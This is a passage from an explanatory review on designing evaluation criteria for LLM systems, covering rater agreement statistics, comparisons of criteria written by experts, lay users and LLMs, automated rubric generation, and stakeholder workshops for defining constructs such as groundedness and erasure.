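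| | Both approve | Only the first approves | Only the second approves | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | 94 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 |
| Pair two | 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |

In pair one, each expert approves 97 items. If they had approved that many at random, they would agree on 94.18% of the items (0.97 × 0.97 approved by both, plus 0.03 × 0.03 rejected by both). Their actual agreement of 94% is slightly lower, so kappa is just below zero. In pair two, each expert approves half of the items, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.88.

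Careful experts could still get pair one's kappa, since nearly all the items may really be good. For this reason, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarize clinical evidence, reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.94 for pair one. But neither number can show whether these two experts would recognize the same bad item, because they never both rejected the same one.

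#### Whether a criterion is sound and whether an output meets it

Experts can agree that "explains when to seek urgent care" is a good criterion and still disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" meets it. High agreement about the criterion is not evidence that they will score outputs the same way. *JHealthBench-L* includes judgements of both criteria and outputs. After the specialists edited the criteria, two other physicians reviewed each one. They gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was near zero.

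Hisada and colleagues read the 93.7% agreement as a sign that the edited criteria were good, not as a measure of independent reliability. A specialist had already corrected the criteria, so the reviewers had little left to object to, and both approved 93.6% of them. Kappa behaves as it does for pair one. The researchers' reading is reasonable, but the figures also imply that the two reviewers gave the same adverse verdict on only about one of the 1,020 criteria. At least one reviewer flagged 65, so another pair of physicians might well have flagged a largely different set.

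The same physicians also judged whether a chatbot's reply met each criterion. Their raw agreement was only 75.6%, lower than for the criteria themselves, but kappa was 0.51. These verdicts are still better evidence that two physicians see the same thing, because both "met" and "not met" were common.

*ClinConsensus* provides a much larger test of this kind. Two separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians judged whether replies from 11 models met the criteria, with each group making 82,500 decisions. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. The mean was 0.772, with a range of 0.706 to 0.837 across the models. Since both groups judged just over half of the criteria to be met, the mean corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5, close to the Japanese result.

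The groups often disagreed about replies that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. A team can prevent some of these disagreements by stating in the criterion whether a hint is enough.

HealthBench's physicians agreed less. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements on the 34 consensus criteria. Nearly every case had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa between 0.35 and 0.4.

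Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement was not due to a few unusually strict or lenient graders. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular combination of reply, criterion and physician. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The figure was 13.4% where the medical knowledge itself was uncertain, so physicians seem able to agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. Adding the missing facts to test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only somewhat, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians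 grading inconsistently.

### What expert time costs

Zheng and colleagues estimate that a physician took 8 to 16 hours to write one case with its criteria, and that review took another 2 to 4. They put the total cost at about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case. These estimates imply pay of 40 to 46 yuan an hour, which seems low for physicians, so at least one estimate may be far off. The Japanese team budgeted one physician-hour per conversation, including both reviews, and paid about 860,000 yen for 80 conversations. Its physicians started with existing conversations and criteria, whereas the Chinese physicians had to invent theirs, but the difference in hours still explains why teams like to give experts a draft.

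Hisada and colleagues saved more time by having reviewers assess the criteria and grade a reply in the same sitting. This made the grading less independent, because the reviewers had just been thinking about how to improve the wording of the criteria they were applying. Physicians who saw only the finished criteria might have understood them differently.

Most product teams can't pay for thousands of criteria. They will probably learn more from a day of an expert's time if they choose the cases carefully. Developers can check whether the medicines chatbot answered in the customer's language, so the pharmacist's time is better spent on customers who take several medicines, are pregnant or describe a symptom that could be serious.

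### What experts overlook about users

Gu and Wang criticize earlier measures of health chatbots for reflecting providers' views and say their own takes the patient's perspective, but they recruited no one to the panel as a patient. Their 17 indicators are therefore professionals' guesses at what patients want. They include a friendly layout and attention to the user's emotions, but none requires the medical advice to be correct. "Trustworthy advice" must include detailed explanations and stay consistent when the user asks again, so a chatbot that recommended ibuprofen to every customer on warfarin could meet that indicator. Valdivia and Burelli's panel likewise predicted what would satisfy players, and the researchers plan to survey players later.

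Expertise can also make it hard to notice what a reply leaves unexplained. Suppose the medicines chatbot tells a customer to take a tablet "on an empty stomach". The pharmacist reads this as at least an hour before food or two hours after, and decides that the reply meets the criterion "gives correct instructions for taking the medicine". The customer skips breakfast, takes the tablet at eleven and eats lunch five minutes later. Asking more pharmacists would not have revealed the problem, because they all know what the phrase means. The team could ask five customers when they would take the tablet, and have the pharmacist decide which answers are safe. If several are unsafe, "gives the time between the tablet and the next meal" belongs on the list of criteria.

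## What each source produces when compared on the same task

Experts and lay users can worry about different things in the same reply. To compare what they notice, researchers have to give both groups the same task. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to experts, lay users and LLMs. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The lay users were five people who had received professional nutrition advice and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

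The three nutrition scenarios were about a sugary breakfast cereal for someone managing their blood sugar, foods for a woman with Crohn's disease (a bowel disorder), and diets for a man who wanted to lose weight and gain muscle. In the three mathematics scenarios, a school student wanted hints for an equation, feedback on a wrong solution, or an explanation of the quadratic formula.

For each scenario, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes reading three chatbots' replies and revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two models from the Claude 3.5 family) did the same with short, one-step instructions. These models were in common use in 2024, so the findings about LLMs are the most likely to be out of date.

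### What each group wrote

In the cereal scenario, one dietitian wanted the reply to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o produced a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which mostly restates the request, and a reply could meet it and still recommend another sugary cereal.

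In both fields, Szymanski and colleagues found that experts set professional standards, lay users stressed clarity, layout and practical use, and LLMs kept close to the wording of the request. For some of the nutrition topics, the table gives the average number of criteria per participant based on the request alone, and then the average number that participants added or revised after reading the replies.

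| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | none |
| Understandable wording | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet, even after reading the chatbots' replies. Before reading any replies, lay users averaged 2.4 criteria about clarity (wording and formatting), while dietitians wrote none. Afterwards, lay users averaged 3.4 and dietitians 5.6. The dietitians evidently cared about clarity too, but may have taken it for granted until they saw how chatbots write.

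These numbers come from very few people. Among five dietitians, an average of 1.2 means six criteria in total and an average of 2.0 means ten, so one dietitian could account for the whole increase. If 30% of lay users would mention diet safety, everyone in a random group of five would still leave it out about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, and adults stood in for the school students who were supposedly asking for help. The five LLMs came from only three companies. Twenty people and six scenarios are enough to show that these groups may notice different things in the same request, which is reason enough to consult more than one of them, but not how large the differences usually are or whether they hold in law or banking.

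An expert's criterion can also be wrong. In one scenario, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student tries to find when they meet by solving 40t = 60t, and gets t = 2/3. A teacher wanted the reply to explain that the student had divided instead of subtracting. But subtracting gives t = 0, which would mean the cars meet before they have moved. The student's main mistake was the equation, which should have been 40t + 60t = 120. The teacher may have covered this in another criterion, but a rubric that relied on the subtraction criterion would reward replies that missed the main mistake.

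Some criteria contradicted each other. After reading the replies to one nutrition request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion that a reply should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wrote, "Don't provide the term glycemic index". The team would need to ask her why. If she thinks the term will confuse people, the team could test that by having a few customers read the reply with and without it. If she considers the index a poor guide to choosing food, testing whether customers understand it won't resolve the disagreement.

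In the hints scenario, a teacher wanted the reply to stop after one step, while GPT-4o called for a breakdown of the next steps. That conflict is easier to resolve because the student had asked for hints, not the answer.

### Learning or overfitting

Like the practitioners who used EvalGen, these participants changed their criteria after seeing outputs. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are improvements or a kind of overfitting. An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. Criteria could likewise fit three particular replies too closely to work well on others.

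Before reading any replies, one dietitian had ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting for a man who wanted to lose weight. After a reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, she ruled those out too. There is a good case for calling this change learning, because she could hardly have listed every fashionable diet in advance, and she found out from the replies which ones chatbots recommend.

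But participants also based criteria on features that the replies already had. One reply opened by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that a reply should say so "right away". Another dietitian asked for bulleted lists after seeing them in the replies. Lay users and LLMs added similar criteria, so the three groups' lists became more alike. This agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are good, because all three groups had read the same replies.

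The LLMs were the most likely to turn features of the replies into criteria. In the equation scenario, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion that the reply should identify multiplying both sides by four as the next step. A reply that sensibly told the student to simplify the right-hand side first would fail it. Szymanski and colleagues report that the LLMs, unlike the people, added no criteria about missing or incorrect content. But the people noted what they liked, disliked or would change, while the LLMs were only told to refine the criteria or create new ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had also written some of the replies.

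The number of dietitians' criteria about follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6 after the dietitians saw how the chatbots replied. This drop doesn't show whether they lost interest in follow-up questions, because they didn't need to add criteria that were already on the list.

A criterion is useful if it still identifies better replies when the replies are new and the people judging them never saw the old ones. Knowing where it came from isn't enough to settle that. "Gives the verdict first" may well help a hurried shopper even if a dietitian took the idea from a chatbot.

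An experiment could test this by asking a larger group of dietitians to write criteria from a request, then randomly splitting them into three groups to revise their lists. One group would first read replies that use bullet points and open with the verdict. Another would first read replies with the same advice and errors, but in paragraphs, with the verdict at the end. The third would spend the same amount of time revising without reading any replies, since people may improve a list just by thinking about it longer. The researchers would then use every list to score new replies from other models, and compare the scores with the judgements of dietitians and customers who had seen none of the earlier material.

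If reading replies teaches people something general, both reading groups should add similar criteria, and their revised lists should match the independent judgements better than the third group's. If people are overfitting to the replies they read, one group will ask for bullet points and the other for paragraphs, and their revisions will help only with similar replies. The result may depend on the topic, so that criteria about unsafe diets are still useful for new replies but criteria about layout are not.

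The researchers would also need to check whether the judges had simply become stricter or more lenient. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, usually about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and participants weren't told it would return. Between rounds, the team used the first ratings to tune its system for selecting ideas. The second round's ratings seemed to show an improvement, but it disappeared once the team corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That change averaged 0.44 points on a ten-point scale and was not statistically significant, so an experiment on criteria should repeat several replies rather than one. The relative importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable,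 which suggests that people can become more generous without changing their criteria.

People may become harsher judges over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, judged unchanged models more severely in 2024 than in 2023. Comparing models with fixed reference models judged in the same period removed this drift.

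### Criteria written by newer models

Newer models still write poor criteria when they get little guidance. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies that are hard to judge, for example because the worse reply is longer or better formatted. People wrote criteria for each request without seeing the replies, and LLM judges then tried to pick the reply people had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.1 was right 51.5% of the time without criteria, 54.6% with criteria it wrote itself and 82.9% with the human criteria. Gemini 3 Pro was right 60.4% of the time with its own criteria and 82.5% with the human ones.

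One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the reply to ask for the rate. The LLM-written criteria checked the arithmetic, which favoured a reply that assumed a rate of 3%. Like the LLMs in the nutrition study, this one missed a requirement that the user hadn't stated. The gap between human and LLM-written criteria is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose difficult pairs.

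LLMs write much better criteria when they can learn from many contrasting outputs. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM compared preferred and rejected replies from a set of about 36,600 pairs and wrote criteria that distinguished them. For each new request, the system selected six criteria before seeing any replies. With these criteria, the judge was 82.8% accurate on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with human criteria. The gap was wider on safety requests, where accuracy was 83.8% with the system's criteria and 92.5% with human criteria.

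This is evidence that criteria drawn from outputs can work on new outputs, but it is weakened because the training pairs came from a collection that RubricBench also draws on. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the test replies may still resemble the training replies. Also, few product teams have tens of thousands of rated pairs to train on.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces rubrics without human ratings. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a request, and the system keeps the one that best separates a strong model's replies from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for anything the rubric misses and removes misleading ones. The researchers tested the rubrics on replies from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, and compared the resulting rankings with those from expert rubrics. Agreement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means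 no relation, rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.428 after two rounds of revision.

The most useful single step in the first round was to have the LLM write deliberately poor replies, have a separate reviewer identify their defects, and turn the defects into criteria. Criteria based on this variety of failures seemed to carry over to new replies. The researchers also derived criteria by comparing replies with one expert's answer, but these overfitted because they made that expert's particular choices into requirements. Agreement of 0.428 is still modest, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

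Examples of expert rubrics may help if they are close enough to the task. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports better criteria when the LLM first receives rubrics for similar questions. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement from rubrics for other tasks in the same collection, perhaps because the tasks differed too much.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) points out that most researchers judge a generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's. This comparison gives an LLM no credit for a sound criterion that the expert missed, and it would have penalized an LLM for disagreeing with the teacher about the two cars.

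### Drafting a definition with AI

LLMs can also help earlier, when a team turns a broad background concept into a systematized one. Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to define "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy" in two ways. The direct method used a single prompt that described the task and what makes a good definition. In the multi-agent method, one agent wrote a report on the literature, others played a panel of experts in a simulated Delphi process, and two more drafted and criticized the definition. The panel on hate-based rhetoric had 11 simulated members, including a human-rights lawyer and a trauma psychologist.

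Each definition consisted of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern described text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression towards it, followed by lists of the groups and expressions that count. Two human experts, one per concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the AI definitions and a third definition that the researchers had adapted from a published paper.

On clarity, scored from 1 to 5, all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got a 1. For empathy, the direct definition got a 4, the published one a 2 and the multi-agent one a 1. The definitions from both AI methods scored higher than the published ones on level of detail and on how easily someone could turn them into a measurement. But the researchers had forced the published definitions into a format they weren't written for, and both experts were co-authors of the study.

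The AI definitions' main fault was inconsistency. One entry's definition named several characteristics that could define a target group, but its list of groups omitted some of them and added migration status, which the definition hadn't mentioned. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The multi-agent method recorded how it reached its definition, but each discussion log was more than a hundred pages, too long for the experts to check in detail.

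Agarwal and colleagues also tested how well labels based on one definition could predict labels based on another. A score of one means perfect prediction, and zero means the prediction is no better than one based only on how common each label is. The two AI definitions of empathy scored only 0.28 in one direction and 0.32 in the other. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since an LLM did the labelling, but the same model can evidently divide up the same concept in different ways. A team that adopts the first draft has therefore chosen one definition among several, perhaps without noticing.

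The simulated panel is a way to get more variety out of one model. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) similarly has an LLM write criteria as an educator and as an expert with more than 15 years' experience. Such roles may broaden a draft, but they don't give the LLM the experience they describe. Agarwal and colleagues don't consider their panel a substitute for real experts or affected communities. They present the definitions as starting points, and haven't tested whether these improve measurement or save practitioners work.

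### The staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues use their findings to propose a workflow that involves each source at a different stage:

- Experts write criteria from the request before they see any outputs, and return to examine outputs if the budget allows.
- Lay users contribute criteria while they try the product in usability tests.
- LLMs work from the request alone, listing its stated requirements and helping people turn vague criteria into checkable statements.

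The researchers haven't tried this workflow in practice, and they didn't test whether criteria from any of the sources lead to more reliable scores. A fair test would give two teams the same hours of expert and user time, have one follow the workflow and the other spend all its hours on reading outputs, and compare how many errors in new replies each team's criteria caught.

Starting with experts is sensible. It takes little effort and gives the team a dated list to compare with the one experts revise after seeing outputs. But if a product can hurt people, that revision should be required. The dietitians wrote more about unsafe diets after reading replies, and participants completed both stages in about 25 minutes per scenario. A team that can hold only one session with an expert could split it between the two stages.

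Evaluators have less reason to wait for outputs before asking lay users, who wrote about layout before they saw any replies. The dietitians had written nothing about layout at that stage. People who first see a product in a usability test may also comment on the replies in front of them and never mention a need that none of the replies address, such as a diet they can afford.

The advice to keep LLMs away from outputs is based on 2024 models given minimal instructions. *Rubricon*'s results suggest that a newer model can find useful criteria in outputs if it looks specifically for defects. Such a model could also write flawed replies for experts to read, which would show them more kinds of failure than three ordinary replies do. The experts should still write their own list first.

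The workflow doesn't specify who decides when the sources disagree. It relies on experts for accuracy and lay users for clarity, but deciding whether to mention the glycemic index may involve both. The dietitian wanted the term left out, but a customer who already chooses food by its glycemic index might want it kept.

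## Stakeholder talks and the difficulty of agreeing on a construct

Product teams usually discuss questions like whether to mention the glycemic index in a meeting, and they may find that they disagree more than they expected. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a researcher working on case-management software who held what she called a "disambiguation session". She asked her colleagues what they meant by evaluation and realized that they were "all talking about completely different things". The designers, product managers and technical staff meant the experience of using the product, while she and the AI engineers meant something else. They eventually settled on groundedness. The product managers found it the easiest construct to understand because it measures whether the customer's own documents support an answer, and it was the one "they were rejecting the least".

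The team could measure groundedness, but it covers only part of what the designers had in mind. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a client qualifies for a housing grant, and the assistant accurately summarizes the grant's history from the customer's documents. The answer is fully grounded but doesn't help her, so the team would need another construct to detect the problem.

The interviewee on the legal research product said that his employer, the vendor, the users and the technical staff had different concerns. His employer worried most about hallucinations. He said that raising a score from 80% to 95% might be a "cool technical achievement", but that the effect on users was unclear. Each group may therefore have trouble using the others' results even when it accepts them.

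### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about a construct may disagree about why they are evaluating, what the construct means, how to judge a borderline case, or where to set the threshold. Each disagreement calls for a different kind of discussion or evidence.

Van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees used evaluations to choose between models, adjust prompts, win funding and comply with the EU's AI Act. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early projects compete for money in an "internal ideas marketplace", where studies of users matter only as far as they advance the project. Someone pitching a project wants to show what the system does well, while a colleague responsible for safety wants to find out how it fails. They need to say which decision the results will inform and who will make it, because reading more outputs together won't reconcile their aims. If there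 are two decisions, they may need two evaluations.

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on AI-generated pictures of South Asian life in which participants disagreed about what good representation meant. One participant in Pakistan asked whether the group wanted pictures of its cities to be "very clean", with no electricity poles, and then argued that such pictures wouldn't be accurate. Another said that officials and ambassadors would want the best images of the country, while people like him wanted the stray cats and the poles. Everyone there knew what the streets looked like, so photographs couldn't settle the disagreement. It would help more to ask what the pictures are for, and to treat "realistic" and "flattering" as separate constructs that a news site and a tourist board could weight differently.

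Qadri and colleagues distinguish such disagreements from gaps in knowledge. In the same workshop, a participant from Skardu described ten days of celebrations for Nauroz, including a contest in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another participant celebrated it with music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Information alone can resolve this kind of difference.

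People can also share a definition but classify a case differently. Suppose a customer's document lists an office's closing time as five, and the assistant tells someone not to come at six. One colleague calls the answer grounded because it follows from the document, and another calls it ungrounded because six o'clock isn't in the document. They can settle this by collecting similar cases, deciding each one and writing down a reason that also applies to later cases, such as "an answer is grounded if a careful reader could infer it from the documents alone".

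When stakeholders disagree about a threshold, they need evidence about its consequences. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees didn't know whether 40% was good or bad. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month. At 95% groundedness, 500 answers lack support, and at 98%, 200 do. The team could follow up a sample of the unsupported answers. If caseworkers noticed nearly all of them, 95% may be acceptable. If some led to letters that wrongly refused people a grant, even 98% may be too low. Deciding how many such letters are tolerable is still a value judgement, and the people who would receive them have a strong claim to be consulted.

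Teams can easily mistake one of these disagreements for another. For example, a designer who rejects every proposed threshold for groundedness may think the team is measuring the wrong thing. Her colleagues can find out by asking whether any score would satisfy her.

### Testing a definition of "erasure"

A team can also ask stakeholders to find faults in a definition it has already written. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) did this with a definition of "erasure" that Corvi and colleagues published in 2025. Roughly, it covers language that disempowers a social group by glossing over differences that matter in a harmful social hierarchy. The definition comes with 12 patterns of speech. Six are "equalizing" and ignore a group's particular needs or history, as in "No exceptions for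 [social group]!" The other six are "homogenizing" and treat groups as interchangeable, deny that they exist or exclude them.

The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York City with 23 adults, each of whom received $75. The workshops used six activities.

| Activity | What participants did | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Real experiences | Heard one to three examples, without the word "erasure", and wrote down similar ones from their own lives | Whether the definition covers what people have met and care about |
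| Own definitions | Learned the word and defined it themselves | Whether the definition has the essential features |
| New examples | Wrote statements that they would call erasure | Whether the 12 patterns cover them |
| Labelling | Marked 40 statements as erasure, another harm or harmless, and discussed why | Whether the definition is consistent and distinct from neighbouring ideas |
| Reading the definition | Annotated a short handout with the definition and its patterns | Whether anything is missing, unclear or wrong |
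| Scenarios | Discussed longer cases, such as a travel app that guesses users' tastes from their names | What would follow from using the definition |

The first three activities mainly provide evidence about face and content validity, and the scenarios mainly provide evidence about consequential validity. Nguyen and colleagues also borrowed four criteria for definitions from political science and environmental policy. A definition should be coherent, differ from definitions of similar concepts, matter to stakeholders (salience) and take account of their different values (legitimacy).

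#### Where participants agreed

The participants' definitions of erasure largely matched the published one. They thought erasure harms social groups and reinforces existing disadvantage, which distinguishes it from speech that is merely rude or inaccurate. Their examples also fitted that definition. One participant was told "you're a Chinese guy" after saying he was Taiwanese, and another complained that people treat India as homogeneous.

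However, those examples matched only six of the 12 patterns. For instance, nobody gave an example of threatening to exclude a group or refusing it accommodations. Participants accepted the remaining patterns once they read them, but Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who were shown the definition tended to say it looked reasonable. Their acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than the examples they came up with themselves.

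#### Boundary tensions

Participants disagreed about whether a dominant group can suffer erasure. They often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not as erasure, because they thought the same words do different harm depending on the group's position.

They also separated exclusion from erasure. They called "This event is limited to women only" exclusionary, but considered a similar statement erasure when it added that trans women should make their own spaces "instead of invading ours". One participant explained that the longer statement implies that trans women aren't women. Corvi and colleagues' list gives "[Social group] only" as an example of erasure, so a rater who relied on the list would probably mark both statements as erasure. The full definition requires that the speech reinforce a harmful hierarchy, which might rule out the shorter statement, but it doesn't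 specify which groups and hierarchies count.

A third dispute was about who is speaking. When participants discussed "What have rich people contributed to the world anyway?", one asked who can do the erasing, since the speaker obviously wasn't rich. That question has no clear answer when the speaker is a chatbot. Another participant wanted to hold ChatGPT and Google to a different standard from a friend, because their answers represent a company. The workshops didn't settle whether raters should consider the speaker at all.

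#### Gaps and proposed refinements

The definition left out some of what participants called erasure. In one scenario, a story generator wrote about a boy and a girl every time someone asked for a romance. No single story is objectionable, and one participant said the pattern would be erasure only if the system kept making the same assumption "even after prompting 100 times".

A rater who checks stories one at a time can't detect this. Suppose a team thinks 5% of such stories should feature a same-sex couple. A system that met this target would still produce five heterosexual stories in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The team therefore needs a construct that applies to a large set of outputs, and it has to justify the 5% target.

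Participants also wanted to include failing to credit a culture for what it created. One described how sellers had repackaged mahjong for white customers as an original creation. Others counted labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA", which they said let people dismiss a speaker without listening.

Nguyen and colleagues propose extending the definition to cover patterns across outputs and the failure to recognize cultural contributions. They also suggest working with stakeholders to specify which groups and hierarchies matter, and perhaps scoring erasure of marginalized groups as more severe. They leave the dismissive labels as an open question because they refer to political positions rather than marginalized groups.

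#### Advice for running such workshops

Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least the activities on real experiences, labelling and reading the definition. The invented examples were less reliable because many made little sense unless the reader knew who was speaking to whom. A team should spend more time on people's own experiences and definitions while a concept is still vague.

The order of presentation matters. In one of four pilot sessions, the researchers presented the patterns first, and participants found them too complex and couldn't see how anyone would use them. In the final version, the facilitators began with concrete examples, gave the definition only after participants had labelled the statements, and removed technical terms from the handout. Some participants then asked to revisit their labels once they had the definition. Nguyen and colleagues also advise facilitators to encourage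 disagreement, ask for reasons and explicitly invite criticism, for example by asking what is missing.

The results depend on who took part. The participants leaned politically liberal, and 11 of the 23 used AI professionally. One participant counted arguments against affirmative action as erasure. People who oppose affirmative action would probably object, and a company that serves them should hear the objection before it builds a classifier. The researchers didn't build a measurement instrument from the revised definition, so the study can't show whether the workshops would lead to better measurements.

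### Starting without a definition

Other researchers have gone to affected people without a finished definition. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-stage process that Google DeepMind used to derive rules for chatbots.

1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes that concerned each community. The researchers had a language model generate conversations on those themes and chose ambiguous ones.
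2. Forty-four people discussed the conversations in eight focus groups, two for each of four communities in the United States: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. They rated each reply before and after the discussion.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, it became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user.
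4. Outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship and mentioned five years of work as a software engineer. The chatbot replied that the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant objected that this could discourage someone from pursuing higher education, and another wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell and suggest someone who could. Three of the communities produced similar rules against making assumptions about users, and the researchers merged these rules into one.

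The process yielded 38 rules, which Bergman and colleagues compared with the published rules for three chatbots of the time: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's own Sparrow. They sorted the rules into ten categories. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the labels they gave to the community's rules, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 11%, compared with 30% to 73% for the developers' rules.

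These differences partly reflect what participants read. The conversations were about topics such as scholarships, the wage gap and the shortage of African Americans in technology, where impartiality is an obvious concern. Participants who never saw a question about weapons had little reason to mention them. So the comparison is better evidence that the developers overlooked something than that communities care less about harm.

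The 38 rules also don't represent an agreement, because Bergman and colleagues didn't ask the focus groups to reach one. They kept a rule even if only one of the two researchers had derived it, so a rule could rest on one person's remark. This is a sensible way to find candidate constructs, but a team would still have to decide which ones to adopt and what to do when they conflict. For example, Bergman and colleagues noticed that making a chatbot more harmless can make it less helpful.

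Qadri and colleagues gave participants more control over the material. They recruited 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India and generated pictures from prompts that the participants had written, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Participants first commented on their own pictures alone, then discussed them in workshops lasting about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good" representation. They identified five qualities in the discussions:

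- **Incorrectness:** a picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape.
- **Missingness:** none of the pictures of an island show a beach.
- **Specificity:** a sari comes from a different region.
- **Coherence:** women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where they would go to protest.
- **Connotation:** every Pakistani man has a beard, which suggests a Western stereotype.

A team could use this list to make a complaint like "that doesn't look like us" more precise. A benchmark can test whether a tower has the right shape by comparing the picture with photographs, but it takes someone who knows the place to notice what the jewellery or the beards imply. Even the participants sometimes couldn't explain what was wrong, except to say "there's a vibe". Qadri and colleagues call evaluations that draw on such knowledge "thick" and recommend using them alongside "thin" ones, such as benchmarks.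 They acknowledge that thick evaluations take a lot of time and are hard to scale.

The discussions changed some people's goals but didn't always end in agreement. One participant wanted pictures of Pakistani women to show traditional clothes, arguing that a small minority shouldn't represent the culture. Another replied that one picture in four could show "a woman from a modern society". This proposal, like the complaint about the romance stories, concerns a set of outputs, and it might satisfy both participants. When nobody finds such a solution, the team needs a rule for deciding.

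### Rules for settling a disagreement

Suppose nine colleagues can measure only one construct for a document-search assistant. They consider usefulness, groundedness and retrieval accuracy (whether the system finds the right passages). Five rank usefulness first and retrieval accuracy last, four rank them the other way round, and all nine rank groundedness second.

| | Usefulness | Groundedness | Retrieval accuracy |
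|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Second places | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Last places | 4 | 0 | 5 |

If the team picks the construct with the fewest last places, groundedness wins, although nobody ranked it first. If the team picks the one with the most first places, usefulness wins. Usefulness would also beat groundedness by five votes to four in a direct vote. The team's preferences are the same in every case, so the voting rule determines the result.

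#### Least rejected

Choosing the construct that the fewest people rank last works best when a team is split and both sides have to cooperate afterwards. The result is also fairly stable. If one of the five people changed sides, the construct with the most first places would change from usefulness to retrieval accuracy, but still nobody would rank groundedness last.

The main drawback of this rule is that a construct may draw no objections simply because it matters little. Suppose someone proposes "correct spelling" and all nine people rank it third out of four, just below groundedness. Nobody ranks either construct last, so the rule can't separate them, even though everyone prefers groundedness. A team that uses this rule should also record what the winning construct would fail to detect. In the case-management example, that would be a grounded answer that doesn't help the caseworker.

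#### Consensus

With consensus, the team adopts only what everyone accepts. This suits a definition that many people will have to apply, because a rater who thinks a criterion is wrong may apply it half-heartedly. Reaching consensus takes time, though, and the easiest way to do it is to drop whatever is in dispute. Johnson and colleagues did this when they left red reflective tape out of their criteria for guide canes. As a result, their rubric can't be used to mark errors in how a picture shows the tape, which may matter to some people who use these canes.

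#### Majority

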